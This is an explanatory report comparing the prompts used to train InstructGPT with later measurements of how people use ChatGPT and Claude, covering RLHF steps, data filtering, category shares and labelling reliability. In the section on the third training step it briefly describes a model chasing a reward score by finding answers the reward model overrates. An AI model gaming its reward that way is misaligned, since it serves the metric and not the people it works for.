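# What people asked InstructGPT and what people ask ChatGPT and Claude: two prompt distributions compared

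## InstructGPT, its training prompts and the chatbots that followed

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI developed to follow written instructions and made its standard offering to outside developers in January 2022. A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, had learned to predict the next word on web pages, and it often treated an instruction as the opening of a page to continue. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, for example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked both models, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

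OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Ten months after releasing InstructGPT, it released ChatGPT, trained by the same method. The prompts used to train InstructGPT came mostly from a few thousand customers who typed them into a test page, chiefly in 2021, while more than a billion people a week now send prompts to ChatGPT. This report examines how closely the requests on which OpenAI developed the method resemble those the public later made.

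### The three training steps

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom Ouyang and colleagues call labelers. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content.

In the first step, the labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The resulting model could follow instructions passably, but writing good answers by hand is slow.

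Comparing answers is quicker, and the second step rests on that. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler saw between four and nine answers from OpenAI's models and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser; a ranking of nine yields 36. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second model whose only output is a number that scores how good an answer is. For a single pair, the quantity that training makes as small as possible is

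−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeler preferred, y_l the other answer, r the reward model's score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores both answers alike, the formula implies even odds that a labeler prefers either one. A lead of one point implies 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training therefore widens the gap in the direction the labeler chose. The researchers also divided by the number of pairs in each ranking, which keeps a prompt with nine ranked answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

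The third step needed no labelers. The model from step one answered about 31,000 prompts, all from customers; the reward model scored each answer; and an algorithm known as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the model so that its answers scored higher. Each round consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score, with no conversation to follow. There is an obvious danger here, since a model that chases a score can find answers that the reward model overrates and people would not like. So the researchers subtracted a penalty:

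r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability for the model from step one, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from that earlier model. OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because the model otherwise got worse at several standard language tests.

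Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. However, any two labelers agreed on which answer was better in only about 73% of comparisons.

### Why the prompts matter

RLHF collects human preferences between answers to particular prompts, so somebody has to choose the prompts. If the set contains no message from a person who has just lost a job and wants to talk about it, no labeler ranks replies to such a message, and the reward model's scores for those replies have to generalize from rankings of replies to other prompts.

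The prompt distribution, meaning the share of prompts that each kind of request makes up, matters as well as the gaps. Both formulas above are averages over a set of prompts, so a kind of request that makes up half the set has roughly half the influence on what the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that because the training data depended on what customers sent, they were "implicitly aligning to what customers think is valuable".

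Ouyang and colleagues also had some evidence that the mix of training prompts makes a practical difference. They trained GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections from other research groups that pair academic language tasks with written instructions, and compared the results with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time over the FLAN model and 79% over the T0 model. Part of that gap must come from the reward model, which the other two lacked. But the model from step one, trained without a reward model on only about 13,000 example answers, still did slightly better than both. The researchers argue that academic collections lack variety and favour tasks a computer can grade automatically, which are not what customers mostly wanted. The quality of the labelers' answers could account for some of the difference too.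 InstructGPT also had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts, though from different customers.

When the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. They suspected this was because few training prompts contained a false premise, so the model had little training in rejecting one.

InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and often handle instructions in French, although its training set contained very little of either. So a model can apply preferences learned from common requests to rare ones. But for the rare requests, the developers have little direct evidence of which answers people would have preferred.

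### The API and the Playground

An API (application programming interface) lets one piece of software use another. OpenAI opened its API, its first commercial product, in June 2020 and described it as "text in, text out" (OpenAI, 2020). A developer's program sent a prompt to GPT-3 and got back a completion, which the developer could build into a product. Unlike with a public chatbot, developers had to request access to a private beta, and OpenAI received tens of thousands of applications within months.

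Even after developers got access, OpenAI reviewed every application before it could go live, asking who the end users were, how risky the product was and how open-ended it was. The company considered products especially open to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts. A tool that drafted advertisements from a template was presumably easier to get approved than a chatbot that would talk about anything, although the chatbot is much closer to what ChatGPT became.

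OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform, and the models were producing 4.5 billion words a day. InstructGPT's training data included almost none of this use, because the researchers took customers' prompts only from the Playground, a web page where customers could type a prompt and read the model's response without writing software. They left out everything that finished applications sent through the API.

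OpenAI took the prompts from its Playground rather than from customers' apps for reasons of consent. Each time a customer switched to an InstructGPT model in the Playground, a notice warned that OpenAI might use the prompts to train later models. Members of the public using a customer's app would have seen no such notice. This was a decent reason, but it meant that the people whose prompts OpenAI collected were mostly not the people who would use the resulting products. OpenAI (2021) itself promoted the Playground as a place to prototype. One of the illustrative prompts in the InstructGPT paper, which the researchers invented to resemble real ones, is a scripted exchange in which a customer wants to cancel a subscription. Someone who entered that prompt in the Playground would probably be testing a customer-service bot.

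Labelers saw the prompt but not this context, so they had to guess what its writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that developers' interests can differ from their users' interests. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

The developers were also not representative of developers in general. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list. The first names on it came from OpenAI employees, and the researchers acknowledged that this biased the group towards the company's networks. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reported that OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021, letting developers in supported countries sign up and start immediately. By then, the first InstructGPT model had been available to customers for ten months.

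OpenAI needed instructions to train that first model, but customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. They were more likely to write the start of a document, or a few worked examples, for the model to continue. The labelers therefore wrote the instructions themselves. They invented some freely and based others on the uses that applicants had described when they joined the waiting list. Customers began to supply their own instructions only after a model trained on the labelers' instructions was available in the Playground.

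### From a test page to a billion users

According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI released the early version whose users supplied the prompts in January 2021. The improved models spent about a year in beta alongside GPT-3, and OpenAI made them the default on its API on 27 January 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that customers could still choose the older GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the new default models on the same human feedback as those in the research paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, but by a slightly different method. The researchers submitted the paper on 4 March 2022.

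OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) called it a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, trained by the same methods and partly on the same data. People had once needed a place on the waiting list to use such a model. Now anyone with an account could use one, and could ask follow-up questions in an ordinary conversation.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatGPT's growth using OpenAI's internal records. More than a million people registered within five days of its launch. It had over 100 million weekly users after a year and about 700 million by the end of July 2025, close to a tenth of the world's adults. OpenAI has since claimed a billion weekly users for August 2026 and 1.2 billion for late September (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*). These are the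 company's own figures, and they probably overstate the number of people a little, because one person can have two accounts or use two devices without logging in. Just over 100 million people pay, or about one in twelve weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

The training set for InstructGPT's reward model contained 26,584 prompts from customers. In July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 30,000 a second, so it received more messages each second than there were customer prompts in that training set.

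The user population changed as it grew. At least 96% of InstructGPT's prompts were in English. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, and that relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia.

Claude is a family of models and a chatbot from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which Claude reads, edits and runs the code in a developer's project.

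Chatterji and colleagues describe the training of later chatbots as a mixture of methods, in which a model may learn from example answers, from a reward model as InstructGPT did, or from an automatic check against a known correct answer. InstructGPT is the case for which OpenAI published both the method and a breakdown of the requests behind it. At first sight, that breakdown looks unlike the later ones. Labelers filed 45.6% of the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset under "generation", the writing of new text, by far the largest category. In a sample of ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025, the largest group, at 49%, was what Chatterji and colleagues call "Asking", messages from people who want information or advice.

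Some of the contrast between "generation" and "Asking" may come from the labels alone, because "generation" describes a type of task and "Asking" describes what the user hopes to get. The contrast therefore doesn't establish that people stopped wanting text and started wanting answers.

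## What the InstructGPT prompts contained

"Generation" makes up 45.6% of the prompts in the table, but the table covers only the prompts left after OpenAI filtered what its customers typed. The filters removed some kinds of prompt more than others, and a few filters probably changed the shares substantially.

### From the Playground to the dataset

When a customer in the Playground switched from GPT-3 to the early InstructGPT model, OpenAI displayed the notice about training and began collecting the customer's prompts. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI also announced the practice in its Slack channel for developers. A customer with a confidential contract to summarize could presumably have gone back to GPT-3, so the notice may have kept some sensitive business material out of the collected prompts.

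Switching models also changed how people wrote. Ouyang and colleagues invented separate lists of typical prompts for the two models. In a brainstorming example from the GPT-3 list, someone who wants names for a baby boy types a heading and the first two names of a numbered list for the model to continue. In a brainstorming example from the InstructGPT list, someone just asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career.

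The dataset excluded prompts from finished applications, so it underrepresents the tasks those applications performed most. A summarization tool in daily use sends summarization prompts all day, while its developer might try only ten in the Playground. The researchers published no breakdown of application traffic, so it is hard to know which categories are underrepresented.

OpenAI then removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text. This method catches prompts that repeat the same instructions and change only the last line, but it misses prompts that put the changing part first, such as a news article followed by "Tl;dr:". Classification prompts often start with fixed instructions and worked examples, so they were probably easier to catch than summarization prompts of this kind.

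Deduplication may have shrunk the chat category the most. A Playground prompt was a single block of text, so a customer who wanted to continue a conversation sent the whole script again with a new line at the end. Ten turns would produce ten prompts, each beginning with the text of the one before, and deduplication could reduce them to one or two. If it did, chat's 8.4% share reflects the number of conversations more than the number of messages. Ouyang and colleagues don't specify how long a shared prefix had to be for prompts to count as duplicates, or which copy they kept.

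OpenAI also capped how many prompts any one customer could contribute. The cap is 200 per user ID in the paper's main text but roughly 200 per organization in its appendix, and a company with several people using the Playground could contribute far more under the first rule. Either cap limits the influence of heavy users, so the mix of prompts depends more on how many customers wanted something than on how often they asked for it. Suppose 99 customers send 20 prompts each on varied topics, and one advertising firm sends 10,000 requests for slogans. Without a cap, the firm supplies 83% of the prompts. With a cap of 200, it supplies 9%.

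The researchers divided the remaining prompts into three sets: training prompts, from which the models learned; validation prompts, for checking progress and choosing between versions; and test prompts, for the final comparison. They put all of an organization's prompts in the same set, so that a model couldn't do well on the test prompts merely because it had trained on the same organization's template. As a result, the sets can differ in their mix of prompts, because each organization's habits affect only one set.

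Ouyang and colleagues filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts only. OpenAI's announcement of January 2022 differs slightly, saying that human annotators removed such information from all prompts before adding them to the training set. If "removed" means that OpenAI discarded every prompt containing a name or an address, the dataset would have lost CVs, letters and people's accounts of their own lives, whereas deleting only the personal details would have left the mix unchanged. Discarding seems likelier, at least for the third training step, because the paper mentions filtering out whole prompts there.

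The researchers also dropped prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, according to an appendix to the InstructGPT paper. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words. But the paper's appendices list prompts of more than 2,000 tokens in all three training datasets, so the researchers presumably measured the lengths before applying this filter. The filter would have most affected tasks that come with a document.

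The researchers also told labelers to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear, and generally when they lacked the expertise to judge the answers. A prompt about an obscure area of law was therefore less likely to get ranked answers than a prompt for a story about a bear.

Ouyang and colleagues give no counts from before these steps, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many prompts each of them removed.

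### The ten categories

The contractors sorted prompts into ten use-case categories. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate the categories with invented prompts but do not define them, so the third column below describes what each category's examples have in common.

| Category | Share of prompts | Task | Illustrative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write something new | Write a Facebook advertisement, aimed at parents, for a given product |
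| Open QA | 12.4% | Answer a question from the model's own knowledge | "Who built the statue of liberty?" |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List ideas or suggestions | "What are 10 science fiction books I should read next?" |
| Chat | 8.4% | Supply the next line of a scripted dialogue | Reply as Marv, a sarcastic chatbot, to a question about the first airplane flight |
| Rewrite | 6.6% | Turn a supplied text into another version of it | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
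| Summarization | 4.2% | Shorten or simplify a supplied text | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Give a supplied text a label or score | Rate how sarcastic the writer of a text is, from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | Anything else, including fragments | "start with where" |
| Closed QA | 2.6% | Answer a question from supplied text or options | Choose whether the earth is a circle, a sphere, an ellipse or a plane |
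| Extract | 1.9% | Pull particular items out of a supplied text | List every place name in a news article |

The shares add up to 99.9%, so each prompt evidently received a single label.

These labels describe the form of a task but not its subject. A sonnet, a sales email and a school essay all count as generation, and questions about calculus and the indigenous people of New Zealand both count as open QA. The table therefore cannot show how many prompts concerned health, money, schoolwork or software, although code was rare in the data.

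Some categories include tasks that their names don't suggest. Translation has no row of its own and comes under rewrite, where one example is a request to translate a sentence into Spanish. Rewrite also includes turning a rough description of a route into turn-by-turn directions. Chat covers scripted dialogue on any subject, with examples ranging from a cancelled subscription to spiritual counsel from an enlightened Buddha.

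The categories also overlap somewhat. "What are some key points I should know when studying Ancient Greece?" is a question the model would answer from its own knowledge, but the researchers file it under brainstorming. They file a question about which programming language a piece of code is in under classification, though it would fit closed QA equally well. A request for a detailed reply to an email counts as generation even though the user supplies the email and the points to make. They also put an unfinished article about cover letters under generation, but an unfinished sentence about a man who goes to market every day under "other".

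Ouyang and colleagues do not report how often labelers agreed on a prompt's category. The boundaries between categories are unclear enough that two careful people could easily disagree. Most disagreements would probably be between similar categories, so they would affect the split between brainstorming and open QA more than the broad finding that customers mostly wanted the model to write things. The researchers relied on that broad finding when they compared InstructGPT with models trained on academic tasks. Generation and brainstorming together make up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and the two kinds of question answering make up about 18%.

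### Checking the table

Another table in the same paper lists prompt lengths and the number of prompts for each category. These counts provide a second estimate of the mix of categories.

| Category | Prompts counted | Share of the count | Published share | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 21,684 | 45.2% | 45.6% | 52 |
| Open QA | 6,262 | 13.1% | 12.4% | 18 |
| Brainstorming | 5,245 | 10.9% | 11.2% | 36 |
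| Chat | 3,911 | 8.2% | 8.4% | 240 |
| Rewrite | 3,168 | 6.6% | 6.6% | 99 |
| Summarization | 1,962 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 284 |
| Other | 1,767 | 3.7% | 3.5% | 72 |
| Classification | 1,615 | 3.4% | 3.5% | 124 |
| Closed QA | 1,398 | 2.9% | 2.6% | 166 |
| Extract | 971 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 149 |
| Total | 47,983 | | | |

The two versions differ by at most 0.7 percentage points. Rounding cannot explain a gap that large, so the tables must cover somewhat different sets of prompts.

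Ouyang and colleagues attribute the published shares to the reward model's dataset. That dataset contains 51,094 training and validation prompts, of which customers wrote 40,983 and labelers wrote 10,111. The count of 47,983 is exactly 7,000 more than the number of customer prompts and 3,111 less than the whole dataset, so it matches neither.

The count may cover the whole reward-model dataset except for some prompts that nobody categorised, or it may come mainly from the prompts for the third training step, which used the PPO algorithm. Customers wrote all 47,329 of the PPO prompts, which is close to the count of 47,983. The lengths also favour this second reading. Weighting each category's average length by its count gives an overall average of 170 tokens per prompt, which is closer to the PPO prompts' average of 173 than to the reward model's 203. However, this reading doesn't explain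 why the count is 654 higher than the number of PPO prompts.

It is also unclear whether the published shares include prompts that labelers wrote. The researchers call the table a breakdown of API prompts, which suggests that customers wrote them all, but then specify the reward model's training and validation datasets, where labelers wrote about one prompt in five. The conference version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the overall prompt data as mainly API prompts with "a small number of labeler-written prompts". One in five is more than a small number, and labelers wrote 89% of the prompts in the dataset for the first training step.

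If the table does include the labelers' prompts, the customers' true share for any category is

(published share − 0.198 × labelers' share) ÷ 0.802

where 0.198 is the fraction of prompts that labelers wrote and 0.802 the fraction that customers wrote. Say generation made up only 25.6% of the labelers' prompts, 20 points below the published figure. Then it made up 50.5% of the customers' prompts, about five points above it. If labelers wrote more generation prompts than customers did, the error runs the other way.

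Labelers may have written a smaller share of generation prompts than customers did. In the supervised fine-tuning data, the example answers have a median length of 18 tokens for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Short answers suggest tasks like labelling a tweet as positive or negative, which is the paper's own example of an instruction a labeler might write. The 45.6% figure could therefore underestimate how often customers asked for generation.

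The difference is probably small, though. Ouyang and colleagues report that the PPO prompts, none of which came from labelers, had a similar distribution of categories. Generation probably made up between 45% and 50% of customers' prompts, with the lower end more likely.

### How many customers

The paper does not state how many customers supplied the prompts, but it does give the average number of prompts per customer. For the reward model's data, the average was 5.35 in the training set and 27.96 in the validation set. Dividing the customers' prompts by these averages gives

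training: 26,584 ÷ 5.35 ≈ 4,969 customers

validation: 14,399 ÷ 27.96 ≈ 515 customers

or roughly 5,500 in all. No customer appears in both sets, because the researchers split the data by organization. The same sum for the PPO prompts gives about 5,700, presumably in large part the same organizations. By March 2021, OpenAI was claiming tens of thousands of developers on its platform, so the dataset probably represents a minority of them.

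The average across both sets is about 7.5 prompts per customer, far below the cap of 200. At most about 205 customers could have hit the cap, because that many would account for every prompt in the sets. So the cap affected few organizations, although it may have removed a large share of their prompts.

The validation customers averaged 27.96 prompts each, compared with 5.35 for the training customers. The researchers almost certainly didn't choose the 515 validation customers at random, since a random draw would have averaged close to 7.5. Perhaps the validation set received organizations that had joined the beta early and had more time to accumulate prompts, but Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference. These customers were about 9% of the total but supplied 35% of customer prompts. The published shares cover both sets, so those 515 organizations carry a good deal of weight in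 them, despite the cap.

The test set is spread much more evenly across customers. Its 3,196 prompts average 1.81 per customer, which implies nearly 1,800 customers. Labelers' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 was therefore measured on prompts from a wider range of customers than the number of test prompts might suggest.

The third training step, PPO, ran for 256,000 rounds on about 31,000 different prompts, so the model answered each prompt around eight times. The number of different prompts is therefore the better measure of how varied the customers' requests were in that step.

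### Length and language

Most prompts were short. Half of those in the reward model's training set had 64 tokens or fewer, about 50 words, and a quarter had no more than 20 tokens. The average was 199 tokens because a minority of very long prompts pulled it up.

Prompt length varied greatly by task. The median open question had 18 tokens, while the median summarization prompt had 284, since summarization prompts usually include the text to summarize. Chat prompts had a median of 240 tokens because the customer had to supply the whole script, often with a description of the characters. Chat therefore made up 8% of prompts but about 18% of the text, while generation made up 45% of prompts but about 35% of the text.

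The labelers' own prompts were longer still, averaging 437 tokens in the data for the first training step, compared with 153 for customers' prompts. This is mostly because the researchers asked labelers for an instruction with several worked examples. They then made many prompts from the same material by varying which examples they included, so the 11,295 labeler-written training prompts in that step represent far fewer separate ideas.

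For the prompts based on waiting-list applications, one labeler turned the applications into vague task descriptions without identifying details, and other labelers wrote prompts to fit the descriptions.

The 96% figure for English prompts comes from an automatic classifier, which Ouyang and colleagues ran over about 110,000 prompts. They suspect that the true share is 99% or more, because the classifier makes mistakes. That is plausible for a dataset in which so many prompts are only a few words long. The remainder covered 36 languages, including Esperanto and Tibetan. If 4% of the prompts were really in other languages, each language had about 120 on average; if 1% were, each had about 30. Spanish and French are on the list, but Hindi and Bengali are not, although about a fifth of the labelers who answered a survey on their background were from Bangladesh. (Only 19 labelers answered it.)

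Labelers who could not read a prompt's language were generally supposed to skip it, though they sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions. OpenAI conceded that training InstructGPT on English instructions biased it towards the cultural values of English-speaking people.

### Guessing what the user wanted

Labelers had to work out the task from each prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues describe three ways a prompt could convey it. The customer could state the task directly, for example by asking for a story about a wise frog. They could also give examples, such as two frog stories with space for a third, or write the first line of a frog story for the model to continue. About 15% of the reward model's training prompts were of this last kind, which the researchers call continuation style.

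The instructions for the final evaluations tell labelers to reward an answer to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user asked it badly. They also warn against inventing details. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, for example, the model should not write that the user can't make it this time but is free next weekend. If an instruction is too confusing, the model should ask the user to clarify. In borderline cases, labelers should choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task.

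That last rule is sensible, but it treats every prompt as though its writer were the person who needed help. A developer testing a product may want something else, as with the sarcastic chatbot Marv. A good customer assistant would not ask whether Google was too busy, but a labeler could see from the script that Marv was meant to be sarcastic. A labeler given only a request for an advertisement could not tell whether the customer wanted to publish it, see how the model handled the format, or find out whether it would write something misleading.

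Labelers marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, and marked the intent as unclear in 8% of the test set. These figures exclude prompts that labelers skipped and prompts that they confidently misread. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, and the customers who wrote the prompts never saw the rankings, so there was usually nobody to catch a misreading.

Early in the project, the researchers asked labelers to mark potentially harmful answers, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. They noted that this was especially hard with prompts from the Playground. An offensive paragraph does harm in a public chatbot, but it may be useful to a developer building a filter for offensive text. They replaced the question with narrower ones that labelers could answer from the text alone, such as whether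 it contained violence. Labelers also flagged sensitive content in prompts and some requests for opinions or advice, separately from the ten categories. The list of flags changed during the project, so not every prompt was checked for every flag.

### Whom the customers represent

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model was directly shaped by the preferences of the labelers who ranked the answers and of the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They also note that employees' networks influenced who was on the waiting list. Customers supplied prompts the model was trained on, but had no say in which answers counted as good.

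The researchers say that OpenAI's customers are not representative of current and potential users of language models, let alone of everyone the models affect. They say the prompts may "in some cases" reflect what the customers' own users valued, but they limit this to what people found the API useful for at the time. Few customers would have kept asking for things that an early model did badly, so a task's low share may partly reflect poor results rather than a lack of demand. The researchers also list OpenAI's API policies as an influence on the prompts. Developers who expected OpenAI to reject a product at review had little reason to prototype it.

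The paper states that it is not claiming that the researchers, the labelers or the API customers are the right source of preferences. It aims only to show that the technique can align a model with a specific group of people for a specific application. It also qualifies one of its main conclusions, stating that spending more on human feedback was a better investment at the time than training larger models, at least for the tasks the API customers brought.

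"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" suggests that developers could eventually train models to adapt to the preferences of different groups, so that people could use a version that suited their values. But it notes that such a model could still affect people outside the group that chose it, and that someone would have to decide which groups to include.

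## How use of ChatGPT and Claude is measured

Contractors read InstructGPT's prompts and sorted them into categories. OpenAI and Anthropic now use language models to label what people send to ChatGPT and Claude, so they can process a million messages without any employee reading them. But the companies sample differently, use different categories and count in different units, which affects the percentages they publish.

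### Units of counting

An invented example shows how much the unit of measurement matters. Five people use a chatbot one day. One asks six quick questions, each in a new conversation. Three each want help with a letter and send four messages. The fifth sends twelve messages while building a small app.

| Request | People | Conversations | Messages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 1 (20%) | 6 (60%) | 6 (20%) | 3,000 (20%) |
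| Letters | 3 (60%) | 3 (30%) | 12 (40%) | 4,500 (30%) |
| App | 1 (20%) | 1 (10%) | 12 (40%) | 7,500 (50%) |

The app accounts for 10% of conversations, 40% of messages and half of the tokens. Letters are the most common use by number of people, but quick questions are the most common by number of conversations.

In the example, building the app takes 15 times as many tokens as answering a question, which is roughly realistic. In a June 2026 report in its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic compared how many tokens different kinds of work-related conversation use. Building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation took about a fifth as many as the median.

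Because of deduplication and the cap on prompts per customer, InstructGPT's shares are probably closer to shares of conversations, or even of people, than to shares of messages.

The number of messages a task takes also depends on the product. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 exchanges in Claude's chat or Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. If bloggers moved from chat or Cowork to Claude Code, writing would make up a smaller share of messages even if they published just as much.

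### The 2025 study of ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues, at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from 15 May 2024 to 26 June 2025 and picked one user message at random from each. They call their results shares of messages, but a message in a long conversation was less likely to be picked than a message in a short one. In the invented example, this method would put quick questions at about 60%, their share of conversations, although they are only 20% of messages. The researchers weighted the sample to match the total number of messages sent each day, but that doesn't correct for differences in conversation length within a day.

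The sample covers only the Free, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out company and university accounts and everything developers send through the API. It also excludes people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, people who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts.

Some of these exclusions probably affect the mix. Schoolwork is presumably underrepresented, and so are conversations private enough that people deleted them.

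People have been able to use ChatGPT without logging in since April 2024, but the researchers had data on those messages only from March 2025, so they excluded them all for consistency. People who don't log in may well have just a quick question, so the sample may somewhat understate the share of quick questions.

To label a message, OpenAI first runs it through a program that removes personal details. GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, then labels the message using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, because many messages are unclear on their own. The paper's invented example is "10 more", from a user who had asked for cultural activities to do with teenagers.

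The model classifies each message by several fixed criteria, including whether it relates to work, whether the user is Asking, Doing or Expressing, and which of 24 categories it belongs to. The categories fall into seven topics: Writing, Practical Guidance, Seeking Information, Technical Help, Multimedia, Self-Expression and Other/Unknown. Each message gets only one category. If a conversation involves several, the model assigns the one most relevant to the latest message.

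The researchers also cut each message to 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. If they kept only the beginning, they would lose any instruction typed below a long article, and the model would have to infer from the article alone whether the person wanted a summary, a translation or something else.

The instructions explain the categories mostly through examples, and some boundaries are hard to predict. "How do black holes work?" counts as tutoring, which is part of Practical Guidance, while "What is regenerative agriculture?" counts as specific information, which is part of Seeking Information. A question about how to cook salmon is also Seeking Information, but one about how to clean a hardwood floor is Practical Guidance.

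### How well the labels match human judgement

The researchers had committed to not reading ChatGPT users' messages, so they tested the labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Three of OpenAI's in-house annotators labelled 149 of its messages, and the researchers compared their choices with the model's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

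where p_o is the proportion of messages on which two raters agree and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Label | Options | Model and majority of annotators | Two annotators, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 2 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Asking, Doing, Expressing | 3 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
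| Topic | 7 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Quality of the interaction | 3 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The labels for work and intent are fairly reliable, but the topic labels are less so. If raters would agree on 20% of topics by chance, a kappa of 0.56 means the model matched the annotators' majority on about 65% of messages. The kappa is also imprecise because the sample of messages is so small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.65.

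In the first three rows, the model agreed with the majority more than the annotators agreed with one another. This doesn't mean the model is more reliable than a person. The majority label of three annotators varies less than a single annotator's label, so a fourth annotator would probably also have agreed with the majority more than with any one annotator. The annotators also received a one-sentence summary, written by a language model, of the earlier conversation, and they may have repeated its errors.

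Some of the model's errors lean in one direction, so they don't cancel out in the overall shares. The model labeled fewer messages as Seeking Information, Technical Help and Self-Expression than the annotators did, and more as Practical Guidance, Multimedia and Other. It also labeled messages as Doing somewhat too often, so the true share of Asking may be higher than the published 49%.

Chatterji and colleagues report agreement for the seven topics but not for the 24 categories, even though some of their most quoted results concern single categories, such as programming or relationships. The test set of 149 messages is too small to measure agreement reliably for each category, since a category that makes up 2% of messages would appear in it about three times.

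The quality labels, which are meant to show whether the user was satisfied, barely agree with human judgement. The researchers kept them partly because they were somewhat related to real feedback. In roughly 60,000 cases where a user rated an answer and then sent another message, a thumbs-up was 9.5 times as likely to precede a message the model labelled good as one it labelled bad.

Chatterji and colleagues also matched messages to 332 of the broader work activities in O*NET, the US Labor Department's list of occupations and their tasks. Two annotators did the same for 100 messages and often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, is 0.37 in the paper's table and 0.27 in its text. For a short story request, for example, one annotator might choose developing artistic content and the other might choose writing artistic material.

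### OpenAI Signals, and a gap nobody has explained

OpenAI now regularly publishes figures of this kind under the name Signals. Version 3.0, presented in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026 and covers July 2024 to September 2026. It includes the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but excludes enterprise accounts and use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers. OpenAI says the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical uses.

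The first version of Signals used a sample of 100,000 messages a month, according to OpenAI's documentation. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that the sample is now a million messages a month, and that each new version adds a quarter of data and revises earlier months. Figures quoted from Signals can therefore change in later versions.

Signals uses the same classifier prompts as the 2025 paper and groups the same three categories (specific information, products and recipes) under Seeking Information. Yet the two sources disagree about how common it is:

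| Share of messages | July 2024 | Mid-2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking Information, paper | 14% | 24% | +10 |
| Seeking Information, Signals | 16.7% | 18.3% | +1.6 |
| Writing, paper | 36% | 24% | −12 |
| Writing, Signals | 34.1% | 25.7% | −8.4 |

OpenAI has not explained the difference, as Search Engine Journal points out. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a third figure for information seeking, 21.3%, which appears to be the paper's average over its whole study period.

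Timing doesn't explain the difference between the paper's last figure and the June figure in Signals, because the two cover nearly the same days. The paper averages its shares over 28 days, so its last figure covers 30 May to 26 June 2025. Chance doesn't explain the difference either. If the paper's sample was spread evenly over time, it had about 75,000 messages for those four weeks, which gives a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts in Signals to protect privacy, but by the formula in the first version's documentation, this comes to at most a few dozen messages in 100,000.

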